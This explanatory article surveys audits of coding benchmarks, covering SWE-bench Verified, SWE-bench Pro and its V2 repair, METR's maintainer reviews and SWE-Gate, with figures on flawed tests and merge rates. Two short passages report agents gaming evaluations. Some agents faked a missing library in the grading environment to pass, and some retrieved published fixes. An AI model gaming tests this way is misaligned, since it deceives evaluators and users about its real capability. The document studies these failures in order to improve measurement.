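OpenAI ran the first large audit in 2024 because some SWE-bench tasks looked impossible, which would make models seem less capable than they were. It hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and each developer had to pass a test based on them.

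Three developers independently gave each task two grades from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue was and one for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if either grade from any developer was 2 or 3. It expected this rule to remove some good tasks, but accepted that to be more confident in the rest.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, leaving about 540. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and drew the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a shift toward easier tasks does not fully explain the increase.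 The screening seems to have removed tasks that no agent could pass.

Both grades concern false rejections. A developer who thought that a wrong patch could easily pass had to say so in a free-text field for other major problems. OpenAI presents the SymPy crash on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` as an example of a good task. A developer gave its test a perfect grade and commented that it covers all possible solutions. That fairly answers the question on the form, since every correct fix passes. But the added check uses only the text from the bug report, so a patch that handled only that text would also pass.

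### The flaws that remained in Verified

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an early estimate of how many flawed tasks had survived the screening. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. The figure rises to 10% if the same rate also applies to tasks that only one or two entries had solved. They estimated a range of 5% to 10% and called it relatively low.

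They chose strict criteria meant to give an upper limit on how many tasks are flawed. For example, they counted a task as flawed because its issue mentions only negative hours but its tests also check negative minutes, although many programmers would have fixed both.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much higher figure. This audit, from February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every problem they raised. The percentages imply the following numbers of tasks:

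| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI's example of the first fault is the task pylint-4551. A user asked that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, should read type hints, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` would appear as `a : String`. The developers' solution included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name:

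`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`, so a patch can produce the right diagram and still fail. The function is also missing at the base commit, so SWE-bench's rule against import errors should have removed the task but didn't. The three developers who screened the task in 2024 let it through too.

The second fault affects sympy-18199, which concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds values of x satisfying xⁿ = a (mod p), meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0. The pull request also closed two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent receives only the text about the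 missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Even if all 362 unaudited tasks are sound, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's upper limit. Both audits examined tasks that strong agents fail, but OpenAI found flaws in 59% of its sample and Brand and Denain in 35% of theirs. A likely reason is that OpenAI used more reviewers, and a flag from any one of six engineers was enough to start a recheck. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although the page still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

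Agents sometimes pass overly strict tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of Django introduced it. Such a test rewards a model for having seen the project's later history in training. Partly for this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

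### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. Each issue includes a human-written list of requirements and a human-written description of any new functions or classes that the tests use. These additions were meant to prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then examined the benchmark as it had Verified.

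OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the procedure. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents that had access to the repository and could run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the task text, the tests and the reference patch before consulting the filter's analysis.

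| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 731 | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with low-coverage tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI calls tests "low-coverage" when they check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete patch can pass. The two reviews differ most in the last row, which corresponds to about 30 and 69 tasks. The engineers tended to find several faults in one task, while the agents and researcher recorded fewer.

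The engineers agreed with the filter to a striking degree. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common verdict. The filter may have been very accurate, but the engineers presumably knew that every task they reviewed was under suspicion, and no sound tasks were mixed in to test their judgment. They did not review the other 445 tasks. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

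### SWE-bench Pro V2

In October 2026 a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. In the earlier notation, the set of patches that the tests accept (G) must equal the set of correct patches (K).

After two earlier rounds of repairs, two audits were run to find the remaining defects. In the artifact audit, a language model compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed what it flagged. In the failure audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two agent programs, and a language model read the failed runs to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The artifact audit flagged 161 tasks. The failure audit flagged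 54, including 39 that the artifact audit had not flagged, which brought the total to 200.

Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks, about two hours per task, each working in a programming language they use professionally. They found that the models' flags were wrong for 45 tasks. Where a flag was correct, they applied the rule that if a hidden test checks a behaviour the reference patch adds, the instruction has to state that behaviour, but not how the developers implemented it.

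In one example, a task from the security scanner vuls, the program lists the applications installed on a Mac. When it could not read an application's name, some agents followed the instruction and used the name of the application's folder, `Sample.app`. The hidden test checks for `Sample`, because the developers' code happens to remove the ending. The engineers added the removal of `.app` to the instruction and did not change the test. No agent tried on the old version had solved the task, but all five systems in the comparison solved the new one.

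Dan and colleagues checked edited instructions with a method they call blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This directly tests for false rejections, because the engineer could not copy the developers' choices.

In all, they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, or 480 of the 731. The table counts each task once, under its main defect:

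| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 |
| Verifier or environment defect | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 is not a count of unfair tasks. In 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for instance to make a script run only the tests that count. Some defects in grading files did change results, though. In one task from Flipt, a program that turns software features on and off, a correct patch has to update a sample configuration file that the hidden test patch also edits. The old verifier could not apply the test patch over the agent's version of the file, so it failed the agent without testing its code.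 Such conflicts caused Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to fail a total of 44 runs.

In V2, Dan and colleagues also apply the patch to a fresh copy of the environment before grading it. The original verifier ran in the environment the agent had just used, so a change outside the patch could affect the result. Some agents that could not download a library made a fake version of it there and passed. Those submissions fail in V2.

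### Why 33 tasks were dropped instead of getting new tests

Another Flipt task requires a cache, which stores results for later use. The graded tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. An agent could therefore pass with a program that runs but never caches anything, because its `getJSON` function always reports that nothing was found and its `setJSON` function does nothing.

A few extra lines of test code could store a value and read it back. The engineers still discarded this task and 32 others with insufficient tests, because the project's policy was to leave the hidden tests unchanged. The only exception was one check added to a test for Teleport, a tool for controlling access to servers. Dan and colleagues defend the policy mainly by arguing that loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. They say less about adding tests, which would bring a task closer to their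 own definition of validity.

Caution still makes practical sense because a new test can introduce requirements of its own, as happened in 53 tasks when Yu and colleagues wrote tests for SWE-ABS. Blind re-implementation could catch some of those requirements, but it could not show that the new test was strong enough. Both an engineer's honest solution to the Flipt task and the useless cache would pass the existing tests. To check a stronger test, the team would also have needed a collection of wrong patches, which its procedure didn't produce.

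V2 therefore provides much better evidence for the half of its definition about accepting correct solutions than for the half about rejecting wrong ones. A person or an agent has shown that each task can be solved, and people have tried out the new instructions. The only check on wrong solutions that Dan and colleagues ran on all 642 remaining tasks was that an empty patch fails, which the original filter already guaranteed.

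All 11 systems score very high on V2. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks, failing four, while GPT-6-Astra resolves 96.9% and the weakest system, Claude Haiku 5.5, resolves 87.2%. On 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues selected as especially hard, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Each task is solved by at least one system, which confirms that none is impossible.

These results clearly show that many of the earlier failures came from the benchmark, but they are weaker evidence that 99.4% of the patches are correct. If the repairs removed all false rejections, then b = 0 in the earlier formula, and the observed pass rate becomes r + (1 − r)a. This is never lower than r, the true share of correct patches, and it is higher whenever the tests accept a wrong patch. The pass rate on a benchmark whose makers have removed only its overly strict tests is therefore an upper limit on an agent's true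 success rate.

### Finding overly strict tests with language models

Auditing a flagged task takes two hours of an engineer's time, which is a lot to repeat for every new benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to automate the search for overly strict tests and used earlier human reviews to measure how well it worked. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task text and the test patch, but not the repository or the reference patch. The models had to imagine competent developers who know the repository and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They then had to judge whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the tests.

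The models rated each task on a scale from 1 to 4. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact message. A 4 means the tests depend on how the developers wrote the fix, for instance by calling a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it at least a 3.

In one flagged Django task, a form field for dates crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue's only requirement is that the field not crash, but the test requires it to return exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. An agent could reasonably make the field return the submitted values unchanged, as it already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

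Aggarwal and Hu compared the two models' verdicts with an answer key. Its examples of overly strict tests came from SWE-bench tasks whose tests all three of OpenAI's developers had criticised for this in 2024, and from SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired for the same fault. Its examples of fair tests came from SWE-bench Verified tasks that all three developers had approved and that at least 90% of the leading agents solve, with patches that differ from one another. On 206 tasks held back for the final check, the models flagged 89% of the tasks with strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests.

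The models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Correcting for the measured error rates puts the Verified figure between 21% and 23%. But the answer key consists of clear cases, and nobody has measured how accurate the models are on borderline ones. The answer key for Pro contained no fair tasks, so the false alarm rate there is unknown.

The top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard resolve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The models flagged harder tasks more often, which could explain some of this gap, but the gap is still more than 50 percentage points among tasks that OpenAI's developers had rated equally difficult.

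### Regrading the failures

A low pass rate doesn't prove that the rejected patches are correct, because the models may have flagged tasks that are hard for some other reason. Aggarwal and Hu therefore ran the regrading experiment in reverse. They collected 2,186 patches that failed at least one fail-to-pass test on a flagged task but broke no pass-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests without seeing the agents' patches, under instructions to remove only requirements that the task text leaves open.

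With a loosened set of tests, at least one fail-to-pass test still had to fail on the unfixed code, the reference patch had to pass, and patches that had passed before had to pass again. Claude produced acceptable versions for 93 of the 108 tasks that had such patches, and declined to change the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Looser tests let more patches pass even when the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They also tried a version that withheld the earlier judgements from Claude and gave it the option of making no changes.

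| Instructions to Claude | Patches that now pass, flagged tasks | Patches that now pass, unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the tests, using the models' criticisms | 61% | – |
| Loosen one requirement, although the tests are fine | – | 29% |
| Decide whether to loosen anything, without the criticisms | 49% | 0% |

This kind of repair can easily make tests accept incorrect patches, as the 29% shows. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the loosened tests accepted patches that the original tests had correctly rejected. The 0% should be given less weight because Claude was also one of the two judges and was partly repeating its own verdict.

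Some of the restored patches have a very strong claim to being counted as correct. One issue requests that pylint, a tool that checks Python code, stop storing data in its own folder and follow a common standard. According to the issue, that standard puts data in `~/.local/share/`. The developers used the cache folder instead, and their test requires it. All 30 submissions failed that test, including one that used the location named in the issue, and all 30 pass the loosened version. The loosened version is too permissive, however, because it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

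If every restored patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would pass 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, a gain of 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit because they inspected only a small sample of the patches. In SWE-ABS, scores instead fell by an average of 14.56 points, so published scores may be accurate partly because opposing errors cancel out.

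The three estimates of flawed tasks in Verified rest on quite different samples:

| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading agents all failed | 14 | 5% to 10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not solve reliably | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% |

### Why audits of failures miss weak tests

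All of these figures for Verified concern unclear tasks or tests that are too strict. Weak tests are only a small part of the faults reported for Pro. They were the main problem in 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks according to OpenAI's two reviews, and in 4.7% according to Dan and colleagues. But Yao and colleagues rejected 219 accepted patches on the same benchmark. With two attempts per task, those patches must come from at least 110 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark. Some of the rejections may be mistaken, but the gap seems too large for mistakes alone to explain.

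Much of the difference between the audits' findings probably comes from which patches they examined. A reviewer who looks only at patches that failed the tests may find correct fixes that were rejected, but won't find incorrect ones that were accepted.

Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so the tasks with the weakest tests tend to have high pass rates. OpenAI's February audit left out every task that o3 solved reliably, and Brand and Denain read only tasks that five agents had all failed. Both samples therefore excluded the tasks most likely to have weak tests. Brand and Denain acknowledge that a passing patch may still contain bugs, which could make scores too high.

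The audits of Pro were broader. OpenAI's filter considered every task, though it relied partly on records of failed attempts. The artifact audit for V2 also covered every task and looked specifically for changed behaviour that no test checks, but only by reading, without running any code. Reading can show that no test ever stores anything in a cache, but it is much less likely to reveal a gap like the one in the Django password test, which looks complete until somebody tries a password that is a number.

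So a low count of weak tests in these audits does not refute the regrading experiments. Those experiments start from patches that passed, so they do not measure how common overly strict tests are.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents, that looks for both tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak. It uses the same two models as Aggarwal and Hu. The models never see how often agents pass a task or how hard it is, so they can't concentrate on the failures. They must also run code to support every suspicion. To show that a test is too weak, the audit needs a counterexample that exposes the fault in an actual patch. To show that a test is too strict, an agent has to write a patch that follows the task text but fails the test. A language model still judges whether that patch is reasonable.

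In the same audit, only 184 of 588 attempts to repair a task by adding to its text succeeded. An added requirement had to avoid revealing the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the whole audit again.

Neither kind of audit can show how an agent arrived at a correct patch. Some agents passed by retrieving the published fix, which no functional test can detect.

### Publishing an audit trail with the score

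Most people who see a benchmark score see none of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it. The director doesn't know that the tests graded some tasks on requirements the agent never received. Ganhotra proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of:

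- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
- which names and other details the tests require without saying so
- what the makers did to keep solutions from leaking to the models
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the conclusions of its two 2026 audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores, or check whether they agree with the verdicts. OpenAI did release the individual grades from its 2024 screening, which is largely why Aggarwal and Hu could measure the accuracy of their method.

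An audit record based on failed attempts could list every unstated requirement without showing how many accepted patches were wrong. It would also need to include the number of accepted patches that auditors rechecked and the method they used.

Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' internal benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what the tasks were or how they were vetted.

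## Maintainers' reviews of patches that pass the tests

A maintainer reviewing a pull request judges more than whether it fixes the issue, because the project's developers will have to read the merged code, extend it and deal with its side effects. A patch can be functionally correct, meaning the program behaves as it should, and still not be ready to merge. For example, it might ignore the project's conventions or change an interface that other programs rely on.

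In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three repositories supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

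The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own reference patches, a random half of those available. METR uploaded every patch to a private copy of the repository in its historical state and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written it. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

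METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also told them not to object to missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. METR removed leftover debugging files by hand for the same reason. Excusing the missing tests and removing the files both favour the agents.

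In the main analysis, a patch that failed the benchmark's tests counts as one that the maintainers would reject. The 31 failing patches provide a small check on this assumption. They covered 27 issues, and only one of those issues had a failing patch that the maintainers found valid. However, METR did not pick these patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

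### Correcting for maintainers who reject good patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, although the projects had merged every one of them years earlier. METR treats the rejection of the other 32% as noise in the review process and divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic scores need no correction because all the human-written patches pass the tests.

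Let r be the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is as acceptable as a merged human patch. In the earlier formula for test errors, the adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of such patches (b = 0.32) and never accept a worse one (a = 0), so the merge rate is 0.68r. If they do accept some worse patches, r is lower than the adjusted score.

METR reports an average gap between the automatic score and the merge rate of 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. Together the two gaps imply the following average scores:

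| | Automatic score | Maintainers' merge rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| Divided by the human baseline | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

The maintainers accepted about 39 of every 100 AI-written patches that passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human-written ones. The adjusted gap is about 42% of the automatic score, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

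The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The 24-point estimate is therefore less precise than it sounds, but the gap is still large at the lower end of the range.

The 32% is probably not all noise, either. Some maintainers may have judged old patches by newer standards. They may also have recognised patches their own project had merged and accepted them more readily, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. The human patches averaged about 90% on the estimates of progress, much higher than on the yes-or-no decision, so many of the rejections probably concerned minor problems.

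The same applies to some of the AI-written patches. If a patch counts as a success when the maintainer rates it as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Nearly a third of the original gap therefore comes from patches that the maintainers rejected but considered almost ready.

Reviewers disagree even when they judge only whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from older repair tools. Five developers judged each patch independently, and all five agreed on 118 patches (62%).

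### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue correctly, or the solution has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for instance, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

Some rejections had no recorded reason. Better functional tests could catch errors of the first two kinds, but they would rightly accept a badly written patch that behaves correctly.

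METR charts the size of each group, with one bar per model, but gives no percentages in the text. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, notes that the maintainers rarely cited damage to other code as the reason.

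The mix of problems also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional errors. Many of Claude Opus 4's patches had only quality problems where earlier models' patches would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

The regrading experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap better tests could close. Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of previously accepted patches, and Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% were certainly wrong. Suppose stronger tests removed 11 to 20 of every 100 patches that METR's maintainers saw, and the maintainers accepted the remaining 80 to 89 at the same 68% rate as human-written patches. They would then accept between 54 and 61, compared with the roughly 39 they actually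 accepted.

| | Accepted out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Human-written patches | 68 |
| AI-written patches, if 11 were wrong and the rest as good as human ones | 61 |
| AI-written patches, if 20 were wrong and the rest as good as human ones | 54 |
| AI-written patches, actual | about 39 |

By this estimate, functional errors of the kind that stronger tests find account for a quarter to a half of the difference between agents and humans. The studies used different agents, and a maintainer may notice bugs that generated tests miss, so the true share could be higher. But a maintainer can also be wrong about a bug, and METR's reviewers didn't have to support a claim with a failing test. A good part of the difference probably lies in code quality, which functional tests don't measure.

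### One attempt, three projects, five models

METR's study measures how usable the patches were as first submitted, and METR does not claim that the agents are unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually receives comments and revises the patch. An agent might need only a minute to shorten a function or follow the project's naming rules if asked, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

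METR's other main reservations are about coverage. The tasks come from a quarter of the repositories in one benchmark, all the runs used the same agent program, and the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a difference between those projects could reflect the two reviewers' different standards. METR checked whether maintainers grew stricter or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same issue, and found no sign of it.

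Even so, the study is a clear advance on METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which METR's own staff judged one model's patches for 18 tasks. The human patches for those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study, so the results are not directly comparable.

METR also looked at whether the gap is widening. Across the five models, the automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate. The uncertainty is large, with a standard error of 5.5 points, and the result changes a great deal with the sample:

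| Sample | Average gap (points) | Yearly growth in the gap (points) | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and repositories | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The row without GPT-5 includes only models that were the best available when they came out. The gap appears in every row, but it does not grow in all of them. METR calls the trend weak evidence, and five models are very few to estimate it from. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that merge rates were also rising, by about 18 points a year after adjustment, compared with 28 for the automatic score.

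METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and about eight minutes if it means a maintainer's approval. Most tasks in Verified are of similar length, so these estimates depend on extrapolation. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not that the overstatement is growing.

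### SWE-Gate: requirements from code review

Maintainers' time is scarce, and their verdicts are hard to reproduce. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn some of what reviewers ask for into tests. Their benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python repositories. Each task has a functional test for the issue and a separate test for a further requirement, called a review constraint.

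The constraints come from real review comments. A language model extracts the requests that reviewers made on merged pull requests, and simple rules discard those about formatting, naming, documentation or workflow. A model then keeps a request only if it adds something to the issue, a test could check it separately, and a plausible fix could solve the issue while violating it. In one pull request to Pydantic, a data validation library, the contributor's new feature worked but would have changed a public interface. The reviewer asked the contributor to add a parameter instead, so that existing programs would keep working.

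SWE-Gate doesn't reuse the original pull requests as tasks. An agent takes the idea behind a constraint to a different repository, plants a bug there, and writes both tests and two repairs. One task concerns saving a table in the file format of the statistics program Stata. The issue asks for an explicit error when the table contains an unsupported data type, and the constraint requires the error message to name that type. The two repairs show that these can come apart:

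| Version of the program | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| With the planted bug | Fails | – |
| Repair that violates the constraint | Passes | Fails |
| Repair that satisfies it | Passes | Passes |

He and colleagues ran every task to confirm these results. A language model then screened the tasks for faults, such as a constraint test that requires something the text doesn't state, and people inspected every remaining task. But like a fail-to-pass test, a constraint test could still reject a new repair that satisfies the constraint in another way.

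Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) failed the constraint test. The agents had received the constraint in writing, so this rate measures how often a patch that fixes the bug violates another requirement the agent knew about. It does not measure how often ordinary pull requests have such problems, because the bugs are artificial and every task was selected to allow this kind of violation.

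He and colleagues also repeated the runs without showing the agents the constraint:

| Model | Violations among functional passes, constraint given | Violations among functional passes, constraint withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 79.2% |
| All four | 34.3% | about 49% |

The written constraint helped, but the number of patches that passed the functional tests fell from about 706 to 644. The extra requirements may have led some agents to attempt more complicated fixes. Some of the drop could also be chance, because each model ran only once per task in each condition.

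Many of these tests are too strict, in the sense used for SWE-bench, when an agent doesn't know the constraint. For example, an issue that asks for an explicit error doesn't imply that the message must name the data type. The 34% figure is therefore a fairer measure of the agents than the 49% figure, although a project's own contributors might have guessed some of the unstated requirements.

SWE-Gate also measures something different from METR's code-quality category. It leaves out naming and formatting, and its two most common constraint types concern how errors behave and how data is described, which a user of the program could mostly observe. Its results support the view that functional tests often omit requirements that matter to reviewers, but they don't show whether the agents' code was pleasant to read or maintain.

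### What newer models' patches look like

No study of newer models repeats METR's design, but two look at parts of the same problem. Snorkel's Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate, based on tests of behaviour, and a "tasteful" rate, which also accounts for bloated code and departures from the codebase's practices. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic rate of 62.1% and a tasteful rate of 34.7% for Claude Opus 5, so about 44% of its functional successes fail on quality. Two language models judge the quality, which makes the result repeatable, but no maintainer decided whether to merge the patches.

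Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found fewer problems. They took 6,728 accepted patches by 18 recent models on Verified, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were necessary, compared with 86.4% for the developers.

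Those figures depend on the same incomplete tests that the patches passed. When Goel and colleagues also used generated inputs to check whether a block mattered, the comparison reversed and the agents were 4.5 points behind. They also found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed change the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on inputs that the tests don't cover. A reviewer who objects to superfluous code may therefore be objecting to a functional risk as well as clutter.

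### Should a functional benchmark count these failures?

There are good reasons to leave code quality out of a functional score. If the score included it, nobody could tell whether a drop meant that the agent had misunderstood the bug or named a variable badly. Maintainers also disagree about style, and in METR's study they rejected nearly a third of the patches their own projects had merged. Ritter considers part of the code-quality verdict personal opinion. Merging also depends on circumstances outside the patch. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 pull requests by coding agents, links unmerged requests to failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also to workflow and timing.

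The argument for including it is that people use these scores to judge whether agents can do a programmer's work. A correct patch that the project won't accept doesn't help the person who reported the bug. An agent can also learn many of the project's conventions by reading its existing code, but it can't discover the name of a hidden function. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this argument, in which maintainers decide what would block a merge. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

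One of its tasks asks for a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The current output is the same either way, so no test of that output could detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line will move. The maintainer classed this as a blocking fault, which is reasonable because the task asked for the function to be used in every warning.

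On balance, a functional score should cover what a test can observe by running the program, provided that the task states the requirement or the existing program already meets it. Under this rule, a patch would fail if it broke other people's code or violated a SWE-Gate constraint that the agent had received. The split warning would not count as a failure and belongs in a separate score. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) takes this approach by having a language model rate clarity, design and fit with the repository independently of whether the patch meets its functional requirements.

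FrontierCode instead gives a patch zero if it has any blocking fault, functional or otherwise. This is closer to how a maintainer decides, but the total score doesn't show how many patches failed because they were functionally wrong. A merge rate also can't be interpreted without a human baseline. In METR's study, the agents' 23% should be compared with the 68% reached by 47 reference patches, which developers had written and already merged, rather than with 100%.

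## Test suites written by hand for a benchmark

Because tests from pull requests can be both too weak and too strict for grading somebody else's patch, some benchmark makers now write their own. Their argument has four steps:

1. The tests in a pull request check one known change.
2. A grader has to judge changes that nobody has seen yet, including ones with a different design.
3. The agent receives only the task description and the existing code, so a fair requirement has to come from one of these.
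4. Whoever writes the grading tests should therefore work from the task description, check every behaviour it states, and check nothing else.

OpenAI came close to this position in July 2026, when it called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers.

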